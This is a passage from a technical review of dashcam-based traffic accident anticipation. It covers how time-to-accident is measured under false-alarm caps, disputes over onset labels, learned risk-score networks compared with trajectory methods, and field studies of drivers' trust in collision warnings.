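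The uncapped measure is still in use. In 2026 Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan treated a larger mTTA as a sign of better early warning, although they also reported average precision.

### Counting only alarms after the hazard appears

Zhao and colleagues argue that the TTAs above 3 seconds in earlier papers came from alarms like the one about the scooter. To correct this, they calculate TTA only from alarms after the anomaly onset, give a missed accident a TTA of zero, and average only over thresholds that keep the false alarm rate (FAR) at or below a cap, normally 10%.

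Their safe clips are the parts of the accident videos before the onset. With a threshold of 0.35, the alarm about the scooter in the invented clip therefore becomes a false alarm, and the TTA falls from 4.0 seconds to 1.5.

Under these rules, a system's average TTA cannot exceed the average time from onset to accident, which is 1.86 seconds on CAP and 1.66 seconds on DADA, the two parts of the MM-AU collection. An alarm that is always on would reach this limit under the onset rule alone, but the cap on false alarms excludes it because it sounds on every safe clip.

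The table shows how the cap affected their own model's results on CAP. The last two columns give recall for half-second clips at two distances from the accident, averaged over the thresholds the cap allows.

| Cap on FAR | mTTA | Average recall, 0.5 to 1.0 s before | Average recall, 1.5 to 2.0 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 s | 94% | 72% |
| 10% | 0.86 s | 67% | 21% |
| 1% | 0.44 s | 34% | 2% |

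Without a cap on the false-positive rate, the mTTA was 85% of the ceiling, so the model seemed to recognise danger almost as soon as people did. A 10% cap nearly halved the mTTA, and a 1% cap nearly halved it again. Recall fell most for the earliest warnings. A model with random scores would have an average recall of 50% without a cap, 5% under the 10% cap and 0.5% under the 1% cap, so at 1.5 to 2.0 seconds before the accident the model did better than chance but caught few accidents. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its early predictions are often spurious. On DADA the mTTA fell similarly, from 1.43 seconds to 0.88 and then 0.52.

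The capped figure is still an average over thresholds from the strictest to the loosest one that meets the cap. Stricter thresholds give later alarms, so the TTA at a FAR of exactly 10% would be somewhat longer than 0.86 seconds.

### Who decides when the hazard appears

These measurements depend on the onset label, which datasets define differently. In DADA-2000, annotators marked the first appearance of the vehicle that later caused the accident. In DoTA, another dashcam collection, they marked the moment when the accident seemed inevitable. Moura and colleagues consider the DoTA definition subjective. They consider the DADA-2000 definition more objective but biased towards early times, because a vehicle's presence alone does not make a crash predictable. The MM-AU project relabelled parts of several collections to make their labels more consistent. Zhou notes that CCD, one of the most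 used collections, originally marked only the accident itself.

A small shift in the onset label changes the result. If the annotators had placed the onset in the invented clip at 4.0 seconds instead of 3.5, an alarm at 3.5 seconds would count as false, and the TTA at a threshold of 0.35 would drop from 1.5 seconds to 1.0. Zhao and colleagues judge the label misplaced in three of the four crashes they use as illustrations.

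*Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) compared the labels with human judgments. Three raters watched five-second windows of video without knowing how the event would end, and decided whether to issue a warning. The videos included 120 accident clips from DADA. In 35 of these (29%), a majority of the raters first warned before the labelled onset, in windows that ended 2.5 seconds or 1 second ahead of it. In 9% of the clips, no window led a majority to warn.

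Some of the early warnings were ordinary caution, since a majority of raters also warned in one of the first two windows in 10% of 30 clips without any hazard. The rate was 19 percentage points higher in the accident clips, with a margin of error from 5 to 32, which suggests that people saw something relevant before the label in perhaps a fifth of these accidents. The protocol of Zhao and colleagues would count a system's warning at that point as a false alarm. The labels can also be too early, as raters warned only 56% of the time half a second after the labeled onset, across DADA and a second set of accident clips.

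The raters also disagreed with one another, so no single moment would satisfy everyone. Any two of them made the same decision on 82% of the windows. Still, the labels are informative, because the share of warnings rose from 25% one second before the onset to 84% half a second before the accident. They are good enough to show that a TTA of 9 seconds is meaningless, but probably not to rank two systems whose TTAs differ by a tenth of a second.

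Labels from several people reduce the effect of one person's judgement. For the 2025 study, ten people with defensive driving certificates marked when they would begin to act in 726 collisions involving the ego vehicle, and Goldshmidt and colleagues took the median time for each collision. The typical alert came 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90% came between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds before. A TTA above 3 seconds is therefore possible for a single collision, but an average above 3 seconds is very unlikely to reflect real anticipation. By this standard, even their own publicly released model warned early, with a median TTA of 3.0 seconds.

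### Scoring at fixed times before the event

For the Nexar challenge, Moura and colleagues cut each test video so that it ends 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the collision or near-collision. A system gives each clip, about ten seconds long, a single score, so the challenge does not measure when the alarm sounds.

Moura and colleagues made the cuts at 1.0 and 1.5 seconds only if the human alert time came before the cut, so the system does not have to predict something that people could not yet see. They used the annotators' second-latest mark as the alert time. They chose it over the median to favour shorter intervals and closer agreement among the annotators, and over the latest mark because one careless annotator could then decide the result.

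For each of the three times, the challenge ranks the clips by score and calculates average precision:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall when the alarm threshold is set at the nth highest score. Suppose six clips, ranked from highest score to lowest, are accident, accident, safe, accident, safe, safe. Recall rises by a third at each accident, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/4, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.92. The final result is the mean average precision (mAP), the average of the three APs. An alarm that is always on gives every clip the same score, so its AP is the share of accident clips, which is 0.5 in this example.

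Average precision (AP) can be calculated without an onset time, and rescaling the scores does not change it. But it covers all thresholds, including ones that produce far too many false alarms for use in a car. Two of the networks in *Beyond the Beep* had almost the same mAP, 0.941 for the medium one and 0.940 for the largest, but the medium one raised false alarms on 9.7% of safe clips and the largest on 4.6%. AP also depends on the mix of clips. Fang and colleagues found that adding safe clips lowers AP for the same system.

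Evaluating only a system's final score for each clip also ignores its earlier output. The system could sound three false alarms in the first eight seconds, give a high score at the end and still get full credit.

### The Separation Score

Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, propose a measure that covers the whole video. They sketch three risk curves that have nearly the same TTA and the same recall at fixed times. One is high long before the onset, another barely rises towards the accident, and the third, the only one that would make a good warning system, stays low and then climbs steadily.

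Their Separation Score compares the average risk score before the onset, s_pre, with the average from the onset to the accident, s_post:

s = (1 − s_pre + s_post) / 2

A perfect system, with a risk of 0 before the onset and 1 after it, scores 1. In the invented clip, the seven risk values before the onset average 0.2 and the four from the onset to the collision average 0.75, so s = (1 − 0.2 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.775. An alarm that is always on scores 0.5, as does one that never sounds.

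Hicsonmez and colleagues calculated the Separation Score for their own model, PRE-ACT, and for a plainer version trained only to tell risky moments from safe ones. On CAP, the plain version scored lower (0.69 against 0.72) because its average before the onset was higher (0.42 against 0.34), which outweighed its slightly higher average after the onset (0.81 against 0.79). Both scores are less than halfway from 0.5, which a model with constant output would get, to a perfect 1. The researchers did not calculate scores for rival systems, because the trained models were not public.

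The Separation Score needs no threshold, which is convenient, but the alarms drivers hear depend on one. If a system's output spikes to 1.0 in one of 50 otherwise quiet moments before the onset, s_pre rises by only 0.02 and the score falls by 0.01, yet in a car the spike would trigger a false alarm. The score also depends on scale. A system that always gave 0.4 before the onset and 0.6 after it would separate the two perfectly with a threshold of 0.5, but would score only 0.6. The score also requires the same subjective onset label as the protocol of Zhao and colleagues.

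### What a reported TTA must state

A TTA in seconds looks comparable across papers, but it is not unless the paper also states the conditions behind it.

- The false alarm rate, and what counted as a safe clip. Safe clips taken from before the hazard in accident videos, as Zhao and colleagues used, may be harder than clips of uneventful driving.
- The recall, and whether misses counted as zero or dropped out of the average.
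- The thresholds, meaning whether the figure belongs to one setting or is an average over many.
- The earliest moment at which an alarm could count, and who chose it. Nexar's test videos have no public onset labels, so Hicsonmez and colleagues set the onset at 2.0 seconds before every event. Their mTTA of 1.29 seconds there has a ceiling of 2.0 seconds, and their 1.13 seconds on CAP has a ceiling of 1.86.
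- The moment that counts as the accident. According to Goldshmidt and colleagues, the clips of Chan and colleagues mark the start of abnormal behaviour and not the impact, which makes each TTA shorter.
- Whose accident it was. When Goldshmidt and colleagues went through the test clips of Chan and colleagues in 2025, they found that the ego vehicle was not involved in 150 of the 163 accidents they kept. A long TTA for a crash between two other vehicles says little about warning the driver.

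A usable report of time-to-accident would be, for example: "The mean time-to-accident was 0.9 seconds at a false alarm rate of 10% on five-second clips of normal driving. The mean includes all accidents that involved the ego vehicle, with misses counted as zero. We counted only alarms after the onset marked by ten annotators, which was on average 1.7 seconds before impact."

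## Models that learn a risk score directly from video

Software that predicts explicit paths has to detect, track and locate every road user before it estimates the danger. The neural networks that have dominated dashcam research since 2016 compute a risk score directly from video, and most published TTA values come from them.

### Why dashcam research left trajectories

A dashcam moves with the car, so stationary objects can appear to move in its image. If the driver's car turns at 10 degrees per second, the whole image slides sideways, and a parked car 30 metres away seems to cross the road at about 5 metres per second unless the software subtracts the camera's rotation. *A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents* describes methods designed for static surveillance cameras as inapplicable to cameras on vehicles.

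Blocked views also disrupt tracking. When a motorcycle disappears behind a van and reappears a second later, the tracker may treat it as a new object, with no past positions to estimate its speed from. The vehicle that causes the crash may come into view only a second or two before impact, which leaves too little history for a steady forecast.

Training a model to predict a risk score also takes much less labelling. Annotators only have to mark whether and when an accident happened, whereas a network that predicts positions in metres has to be trained on accurate positions for every road user, usually from lidar or radar.

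### The 2016 network and its loss

Chan and colleagues kept the object detector but dropped the path prediction. In each frame, the detector finds the road users, and a second network converts each road user and the whole frame into separate lists of numbers that describe their appearance. An attention step gives each road user a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system computes the weighted sum of the road users' lists and joins it to the list for the whole frame. A recurrent network processes the combined lists frame by frame and outputs the risk score.

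The weights change with every frame because they depend on each road user's appearance and on the recurrent network's memory of earlier frames. If the raw scores for three vehicles are 2, 0 and 0, the usual formula (e raised to each score, divided by the sum of those powers) gives the first vehicle 79% of the weight. The training videos have no labels for the dangerous vehicle, so the network learns to weight it heavily only because doing so reduces the error in the final score.

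Training minimises a measure of that error, called the loss. For an accident video it is

loss = −Σ e^(−max((τ − t)/f, 0)) × log(aₜ)

and for a safe video it is

loss = −Σ log(1 − aₜ)

where aₜ is the risk score at frame t, τ is the frame in which the accident begins, f is the number of frames per second, and the sum runs over all frames. The fraction (τ − t)/f is the time left before the accident in seconds. *Cognitive Accident Prediction in Driving Scenes* (2022) describes the purpose of this exponential loss as penalising late predictions.

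The weight on a frame is 1 once the accident has begun, 0.37 one second before, 0.14 two seconds before, and 0.01 at 4.5 seconds before, where Chan and colleagues' clips start. A score of 0.1 therefore adds 0.85 to the loss one second before the accident but only 0.03 at the start of the clip. A score of 0.9 on any frame of a safe clip adds 2.3.

These weights also change what the score means. Suppose a kind of scene appears equally often in safe clips and in accident clips one second before the crash. The combined loss is −0.37·log(a) − log(1 − a), which is lowest at a = 0.37 / 1.37 = 0.27. The network should therefore learn a score of 0.27 for a scene that leads to a crash half the time. Because the score is not a collision probability, the cost rule of Motro and colleagues cannot set its alarm threshold directly.

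Later researchers modified parts of this basic design. Suzuki and colleagues adjusted the weights during training according to the mean TTA the network had reached so far. The 2021 attention network also weights past frames, so an informative frame from a second earlier can count for more than the latest one. Zhao and colleagues object to a more basic part of the design, which labels every frame of an accident clip 1, even those before anything dangerous has happened. The exponential weights reduce the effect of those wrong labels but do not correct them.

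### Scores for twenty future moments

People disagree about when a scene becomes risky, but they can mark the moment of a crash precisely. Zhao and colleagues therefore train their network to predict when an accident will happen. It outputs 20 scores, for accidents 0.1 seconds ahead, 0.2 seconds ahead, and so on up to 2.0 seconds. If a training clip ends 0.8 seconds before the crash, the eighth score has the label 1 and the other nineteen have the label 0. If the crash is more than two seconds away, all twenty labels are 0. The loss weights an error on a positive label ten times as heavily as an error on a negative one. The alarm sounds when any score passes the threshold.

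The network receives half a second of video, five frames at a time. Its filters span several frames as well as an area of the image, so they can respond to motion. A transformer then calculates all 20 scores at once. Zhao and colleagues tested the two changes separately on CAP, with FAR limited to 10%.

| Network | mTTA | Average recall, 0.5 to 1.0 s before |
|---|---|---|
| One score, frames encoded singly | 0.54 s | 39% |
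| One score, half-second clips | 0.73 s | 56% |
| Twenty scores, frames encoded singly | 0.46 s | 34% |
| Twenty scores, half-second clips | 0.86 s | 67% |

Predicting 20 scores helped only with the half-second clips. When the network encoded frames one at a time, it made the warnings later and less complete. This makes sense, because a network can tell a crash 0.8 seconds away from one 1.6 seconds away only if it can judge how fast the gap is closing.

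The labels are also stricter than necessary, because when the crash is 0.8 seconds away, a prediction of 0.7 seconds counts as just as wrong as one of 2.0 seconds. Zhao and colleagues evaluate the alarms but not the predicted times, so the claim that the 20 scores are easier to interpret is untested.

### Risk that has to rise

Two systems from 2026 train the score to rise as the crash approaches. *RiskProp* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels the collision frame 1 and the first frame of the training clip 0, and leaves the frames between them unlabelled. It labels every frame of safe videos 0.

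For each unlabelled frame, the network learns from its own prediction for the next frame. The loss includes the squared difference between the raw scores of neighbouring frames, which the network then converts to risks between 0 and 1. Training treats the later score as fixed, so this penalty changes only the earlier one. If a frame has a raw score of 0 (a risk of 0.5) and the next has 2 (a risk of 0.88), the penalty is 4, and training raises the earlier score. Over many rounds, the high score at the collision spreads backwards through the video. The penalty alone would not stop it from reaching the start, but the network also has to give low scores to similar calm scenes in safe videos.

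A second penalty discourages the risk score from falling between an earlier and a later frame of the same accident video. If the earlier frame has a risk of 0.6 and the later one 0.4, the penalty is 0.2 plus a very small margin. This can be a mistake when the video contains an earlier danger that passed, such as a scooter that cuts in and pulls away, because the risk did fall. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the score for the scooter or by raising the score for the empty road after it, but raising the score for the empty road would cause false alarms.

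Zou and colleagues tested each penalty on CAP, using recall averaged over three intervals before the crash and over the thresholds that kept FAR at or below 10%. With labels on the first and last frames alone, average recall was 36%. The first penalty raised it to 47%, the second to 38%, and both together to 48%. A version trained with human labels for the anomaly onset also reached 48%, so training did not require those subjective labels. The network trained without them had an mTTA of 1.21 seconds, compared with 1.20 for the version with them.

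PRE-ACT, the network of Hicsonmez and colleagues, learns a fixed curve. The target risk is 0 until two seconds before the accident and then follows

r = (1 − e^(−3u)) / (1 − e^(−3))

where u is the share of those two seconds that has passed. The target is 0.56 at 1.5 seconds before the accident, 0.82 at 1.0 and 0.94 at 0.5. The network also learns to separate the last two seconds from earlier driving, and to rank two moments of the same video by how close they are to the crash.

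The curve's main weakness is that it is the same for every accident. A child who runs out from behind a parked van may be visible for only 0.7 seconds, yet the target is already 0.82 one second before the accident. The child is not in the image at that point, so the network can learn that value only by giving higher scores to parked vans in general.

On CAP, PRE-ACT had an mTTA of 1.13 seconds, compared with 1.11 without the rising curve or the ranking. The rising curve mainly improved average recall, from 42% to 48%. The warning time benefited instead from the underlying video network, VideoMAE, which other researchers had pre-trained on a large collection of general videos. When Hicsonmez and colleagues replaced it with a network pre-trained on single images, the mTTA fell to 0.72 seconds.

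### Results under one protocol

The table compares three systems on CAP, with FAR limited to 10%. GSC is a 2023 network that represents road users and their relations as a graph. Scoring at random would give an average recall of 5%.

| System | Average recall, 0.5 to 1.0 s before | 1.0 to 1.5 s before | 1.5 to 2.0 s before | mTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSC | 42% | 30% | 20% | 0.82 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | 67% | 40% | 21% | 0.86 s |
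| PRE-ACT | 78% | 47% | 20% | 1.13 s |

The newer systems are much better in the last second before the crash, but all three are about equally poor 1.5 seconds or more before it, partly because many crashes are not yet visible then. Under a 1% cap, PRE-ACT's average recall for the earliest interval was only 2.5%.

The figures in the table are not exactly comparable, because Hicsonmez and colleagues copied those for the other two systems from Zhao and colleagues, and the test videos were probably not the same. PRE-ACT's 800 test videos are about 8% of its CAP videos, while Zhao and colleagues set aside about 20% of their data. When Zou and colleagues retrained GSC for their own comparison, its mTTA was 0.91 seconds instead of 0.82. A difference of 0.04 seconds between two systems therefore means little, while PRE-ACT's lead of 0.26 seconds is probably real. RiskProp's 1.21 seconds should be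 compared with the retrained GSC figure, not with the figures in this table.

Limiting the false alarm rate can also change which system looks best. When Zou and colleagues tested systems on CAP with no limit, the 2021 attention network had the highest average recall, at 90% compared with 85% for RiskProp. When they limited the false alarm rate to 10%, the attention network's average recall was 36% and RiskProp's was 48%.

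### Whole scenes instead of objects

Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan found that detecting and describing road users one by one takes 123 billion arithmetic operations per frame for an average scene with about six objects, and 322 billion for a crowded one with 19. Their network, VAGNet, instead feeds the current frame and the previous 15 into a later version of VideoMAE, which describes the scene as a whole. Two smaller networks then relate each frame's description to those of earlier frames and calculate the risk.

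VAGNet needs about 102 billion operations per frame, regardless of how many road users are in view. It processed 38 frames a second on a modest graphics processor, compared with 8 to 23 for four systems that represent each object separately. Its average precision on Chan and colleagues' clips was 78%, compared with 48% for the 2016 network.

Most of that improvement came from the pre-trained video network. When Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan replaced it with VGG16, an older network that processes single images, average precision on the same clips fell to 55%. They suggest that large video networks learn the outlines of objects without a separate detector.

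The warning times are much less convincing. On Nexar, VAGNet had an average precision of 81%, but its uncapped mTTA was 4.69 seconds on five-second clips. An alarm that was always on would have an mTTA of 5 seconds, so VAGNet's risk score must have exceeded most thresholds almost from the first frame.

### Large video models trained on the driver's own collisions

Many networks have been trained on any accident in view, including crashes between other vehicles. About 40% of the accidents in DADA-2000 and about 44% of those in DoTA do not involve the ego vehicle. A network trained on these datasets learns to raise an alarm about a crash two lanes away. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained BADAS on normal driving and only those collisions and near-collisions that involved the ego vehicle.

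BADAS uses V-JEPA2, a large network that learned from general video by predicting the content of hidden parts. BADAS divides 16 frames into 2,048 small blocks, each spanning two frames, and combines them into one collision probability. Training the whole network on crash footage made the largest difference, raising average precision to 0.93, from 0.71 when only a simple final layer was trained.

Goldshmidt and colleagues trained one version of their model on Nexar's 1,500 public videos and another on 40,000 private ones. On the Nexar test set, the larger collection raised average precision from 0.86 to 0.91. Average precision grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of videos, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data by about the same factor.

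Starting the positive label 2.0 seconds before the crash instead of 1.0 raised recall from 90% to 96% and lowered precision from 79% to 74%. Even with the one-second label, the mTTA was 3.1 seconds. A network that learned to recognise only the last second before a crash should not warn three seconds ahead, so some of the early alarms were probably false alarms that happened to precede a real accident.

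The first commercial version took 2.5 seconds to process each stretch of video, which is too slow for a warning device in a car. It was also unreliable in rare situations, and its single score did not show which road user had caused an alarm. For the 2026 version, Goldshmidt and colleagues collected more rare cases, trained smaller networks to imitate the large one, and added heatmaps and short text explanations.

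### Silent, observe or alert

A system that uses a threshold can only sound an alarm or stay silent at any moment. VLALERT, the system in *Observe Before You Alert*, adds a third option. Once a second it chooses to stay silent, observe or alert, and its choice sets the spacing of the next eight video frames it receives. After a silent decision, the frames are spread over a long period to give context. After an alert, they are close together to capture fast motion. After an observe decision, which makes no sound, the spacing is in between.

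VLALERT builds on Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model. The model writes a short note on the safety evidence in each frame, such as "pedestrian crossing from right curb". A small network estimates the danger from the model's internal activity as the model writes these notes, and a second network chooses the action. Fixed rules then limit the alarms. The system can go straight from silent to alert only if the probability of an alert is above 60%. The driver hears an alarm only after two alert decisions in a row, and after each alarm no new one can sound for three seconds.

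VLALERT was tested on 1,219 videos with 11,149 one-second decisions, and an alert counted as correct if it came within five seconds before the event. The system alerted in 88.4% of the dangerous videos, but its precision per decision was only 0.188, so about four in five alert decisions were wrong.

The other published scores imply that about 12% of all decisions fell in the five seconds before an event, so random alerts would have a precision of about 0.12. They also imply that VLALERT alerted at about 41% of the remaining moments, before the rules for merging alarms were applied. An alarm that sounded in a random 41% of seconds would catch about 93% of five-second danger periods, so VLALERT's recall of 88.4% does not by itself show that it can anticipate events.

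The ranking results are better evidence. The system scored a moment shortly before an event higher than another moment 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the public version of BADAS and 50% for chance. This comparison probably underrates BADAS, because the researchers kept V-JEPA2 frozen and trained only the final layers. The observe action added little. Training the system to choose only between silent and alert lowered average precision from 0.184 to 0.175 or 0.179, depending on how the researchers relabelled the observe decisions. Only about 5% of the training decisions had the observe label, and nearly all came from one dataset.

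Vision-language models not trained on crashes do worse. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve video-language models on accident-warning tasks built from Nexar videos. Some responded far too often. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, gave three or more warnings in 53 of 100 warning periods. Others rarely responded, and MMDuet2, which is designed to respond unprompted, gave no warning in any of the 100 periods.

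The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 75 out of 100 on a measure that rewards a single, well-timed warning. A small model's score rose from 42 to 88 after training on general video data and 1,368 purpose-built examples, 600 of which were accident warnings. The penalty for poor timing is small, and a warning five seconds too early loses only 22% of its value.

### Learned scores against explicit trajectories

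Path-based systems can learn from ordinary driving, which is plentiful. *Global Feature Aggregation for Accident Anticipation* (2020) describes a network by Yao and colleagues that was trained only on normal videos and then tested on videos of accidents. A model that learns a risk score needs both crash clips and safe clips that resemble them in every respect except the danger.

The Car Crash Dataset (CCD) fails that requirement. It has 1,500 accident clips, mostly low-quality YouTube footage, and 3,000 high-quality safe clips from a different collection. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, who excluded CCD from their tests, report that many networks reach an average precision above 99% on it, probably because they detect the poor image quality rather than the danger.

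Learned scores can also lose accuracy on roads and cameras that differ from the training data. Hicsonmez and colleagues trained PRE-ACT on CAP and tested it on Nexar without further training. Its average recall was 36%, compared with 51% after additional training on Nexar, and its mTTA fell from 1.29 to 1.02 seconds. The same network did slightly better on DADA than one trained on DADA, but some of the test accidents may have been in its training set, since CAP includes videos from DADA-2000, according to Zou and colleagues.

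The geometry behind a path-based system is the same in every country, but its learned parts still have to transfer. A forecaster trained where people drive on the right has learned driving patterns that don't fit Britain, where people drive on the left. The system's distance estimates also depend on the camera's focal length and mounting height.

Alarms from path-based systems are easier to trace than those from a learned score, and engineers can test the decision rule on thousands of simulated encounters without producing any video. To explain a learned score, researchers usually make heatmaps of the image regions that influenced it. VAGNet's heatmaps concentrate on nearby objects, which is reassuring, but they don't show whether the network responded to a vehicle's movement or only to its size. VLALERT's notes are easier to read than heatmaps, but its training doesn't ensure that a note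 names the real cause of an alarm.

Failures of learned scores are also hard to predict. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan show a false alarm and a missed accident, and observe that a near pass and a crash can look almost the same from a dashcam. In a simulated test, VLALERT did worst on crashes involving a single vehicle. Its developers attribute this to the lack of a second road user and to notes that rarely describe a vehicle's own motion.

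The BADAS experiments provide the most direct comparison between the two approaches. Goldshmidt and colleagues tested an open-source forward collision warning program that detects vehicles and lanes and raises an alarm when an object comes within a set distance. The table gives the probability that a random accident clip scores higher than a random safe one, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Test set | Accident clips | Safe clips | Distance rule | BADAS, public data | BADAS, private data |
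|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar | 672 | 672 | 64% | 88% | 91% |
| DADA-2000 | 75 | 38 | 78% | 77% | 87% |
| DoTA | 327 | 40 | 69% | 70% | 72% |

The learned score did far better than the distance rule on Nexar, but the version trained on public data did no better than the rule on the other two sets. Nexar is the largest set, but it is the company's own and contains the same kind of footage that BADAS trained on. The rule is a weak baseline because it uses only current distance, without closing speed or predicted paths. Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute its poor results to false alarms in dense traffic, as one would expect from a fixed-distance test.

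In an indirect comparison, Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan replaced the description of each road user's appearance in the 2020 network that models uncertainty with the geometry of the bounding boxes. Average precision fell from 75% to 63% on DoTA, from 64% to 57% on DADA and from 73% to 71% on Nexar. Appearance therefore adds information that the boxes lack, though not much on Nexar.

Neither experiment compares a learned score with a collision probability estimated by a modern trajectory forecaster. That comparison would need crash videos from cameras with a known focal length and mounting height, so that the forecaster could use distances in metres. Crash clips collected from the web rarely include this information.

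## False alarms and drivers' trust in warnings

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997), written when direct driver warnings were still mostly planned, explains that a system can detect nearly every hazard and seldom make a mistake, yet still give mostly false alarms, because collisions take up a tiny fraction of driving time. This low base rate also limits path forecasts and learned risk scores once they run in a real car.

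### Why most alarms are false

Here is an invented example. A driver meets one real hazard in every 100 hours of driving. The warning system catches 90% of hazards and raises one false alarm an hour. Over 100 hours it sounds, on average, 0.9 true alarms and 100 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) = 0.9%.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. Catching every hazard would raise that share only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms to one every 10 hours would raise it to 8%, and reducing them to one every 100 hours would raise it to 47%.

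The invented hazard rate is too high if "hazard" means a crash. In *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation*, Nodine, Lam and colleagues (2011) analysed a test in which 108 people in Michigan drove cars with a prototype warning system. The drivers covered 213,000 miles and had three crashes, only one of them a rear-end collision. The forward collision warning triggered about 850 times. Those alarms may still have been useful, because the crash count excludes any crashes they prevented.

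### False alarms and nuisance alarms

A false alarm is a warning given when no collision is developing. For example, a car enters a bend and the alarm sounds for a road sign that is briefly straight ahead but stands well off the road. A nuisance alarm is a warning about a real conflict that the driver is already handling. For example, the car in front signals and slows to turn at a junction, and the alarm sounds after the driver behind has seen it and eased off the accelerator.

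Nodine and colleagues define "false alert" in two ways. When they assess drivers' opinions, it means any forward alert without a target in the car's path, including one triggered by a road sign. When they assess the warning logic, it means an alert caused by noise or interference when no object or threat is present, and an alert triggered by a road sign counts as an "out-of-path nuisance" instead. Counts of false alarms are therefore hard to compare, and a system can seem to improve only because the definition has narrowed.

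Lees and Lee's driving simulator study, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, classifies alarms by whether they make sense to the driver. Its false alarms are random, and the driver cannot interpret them. Its "unnecessary" alarms come in situations that meet the algorithm's criteria for a hazard but do not seem hazardous to the driver. Drivers can learn what the system reacts to from an alarm about a turning car, but not from a random one.

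Some alarms fit neither description well. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on forward collision warning, points out that an alert can become unnecessary when the situation changes after it sounds. For example, a car ahead may brake hard, setting off a reasonable alarm, and then turn off the road two seconds later. Earlier alarms leave more time for such changes, so a system that warns earlier will raise more unnecessary alarms even if its sensors are perfect.

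Engineers can remove the alarm about the road sign by improving detection and forecasting, but removing the alarm about the turning car requires information about the driver, which a camera facing the road cannot supply.

### From benchmark rates to alarms per minute

A minute of driving contains 120 half-second clips. Zhao and colleagues usually cap the false alarm rate at 10% in their tests, which would allow up to 12 wrongly flagged clips a minute. Their strict cap of 1% would allow 1.2. They suggest a limit of one false alarm a minute, or 0.83% of clips, so a system at the 1% cap would still exceed it if every flagged clip sounded a separate alarm.

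In practice, flagged clips cluster, because whatever triggers a false flag usually stays in view for a while. If they come in runs of five on average, the driver hears 2.4 alarms a minute at the 10% cap and about one every four minutes at the 1% cap.

The false alarm rate may be lower on ordinary roads, which are probably calmer than the safe clips in the tests. But the tests use equal numbers of accident and safe clips, which makes alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be in a car. If a system has 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, 89% of its alarms on such a test are correct. Over the 100 hours of the invented example, the same system would flag 72,000 safe clips. Even if these came in runs of five and each run counted as one alarm, there would be 14,400 false alarms for 0.8 true ones.

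### Counting events

Because of clustering, it makes more sense to count events than clips. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted events for automated cars in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They studied four planners, networks that turn camera images into a path for the car to follow. Their monitor, RiskMonitor, uses a planner's internal outputs to estimate the probability that the planned path will come too close to another road user.

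Xiong and colleagues treated a run of consecutive alarms as one event, which was false if nothing dangerous occurred during it or in the next three seconds. They also counted a run of dangerous moments as one collision episode, and the monitor had to raise an alarm between three seconds before the episode began and its end. They then set the alarm threshold to produce a chosen number of false events.

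With one false event every two minutes, the best version of RiskMonitor detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. A simple rule that checked whether the planned path overlapped the predicted positions of other road users performed comparably only up to about one false event a minute. Allowing more false events did not help the rule detect more collisions, because it gave a score of zero to every situation in which it predicted no overlap.

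These figures come from a setting where the base rate of hazardous episodes was extremely high. An episode was a planned path that would pass within a metre of a road user, not an actual crash, and the planners produced a new one every 26 to 45 seconds. If a monitor detects half of 100 such episodes in 50 minutes of driving and raises 25 false alarms, two-thirds of its alarms are true. If there were only one hazard per 100 hours, false alarms at the same hourly rate would total 3,000 per hazard.

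Xiong and colleagues' test recordings contained only 50 minutes of driving, which they acknowledge was too little to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a system stays below that rate takes about three hours of driving without a false alarm, or about 300 hours for a rate of one per 100 hours. Most collections of crash clips are much too short for this.

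### How often alarms sound in real cars

The cars in the Michigan test covered 213,309 miles in 6,164 hours, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Field Operational Test Final Program Report* (2013). The forward warning triggered 0.4 times per 100 miles, or about once in seven hours. Even if every alert were false, the false alarm rate would be about 0.002% with the driving divided into half-second clips.

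Nodine and colleagues reviewed video of these alerts and found that half were for something in the car's path. The share was 88% for alerts about moving objects but only 8% for alerts about stopped ones. Most of the other stopped-object alerts were for roadside signs and similar objects, often at the start of a bend, where a straight-line projection of the car's course leads off the road.

Drivers noticed the errors even at this low rate. In the survey after the test, 63% reported warnings they had not needed, and false warnings made up half of the answers about what they liked least. Yet more than half thought the warnings came about as often as they should, and only a third found the unneeded ones too frequent. The unneeded warnings annoyed 56% of drivers aged 20 to 30, compared with 17% of those in their sixties. Some drivers in focus groups reported that unneeded warnings had made them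 distrust the system or begin to ignore it.

Most of these answers concern the whole system, which also warned of lane drift, unsafe lane changes and sharp curves. It produced about three alerts an hour, and only one in twenty was a forward warning. So the survey gives only indirect evidence about forward warnings.

### What drivers do when the alarm sounds

In *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016) followed 1,958 owners of General Motors cars for about a year. The cars had a camera-based forward alert that drivers could set to early, medium or late, or turn off. At the early setting, the median car gave 1.1 imminent-crash alerts per 100 miles. The researchers sorted the alerts by what the vehicle ahead did next, and recorded whether the driver braked between 0.4 and 3 seconds after each one.

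| Situation | Share of alerts | No braking |
|---|---|---|
| Closing on a slowing vehicle | 19% | 19% |
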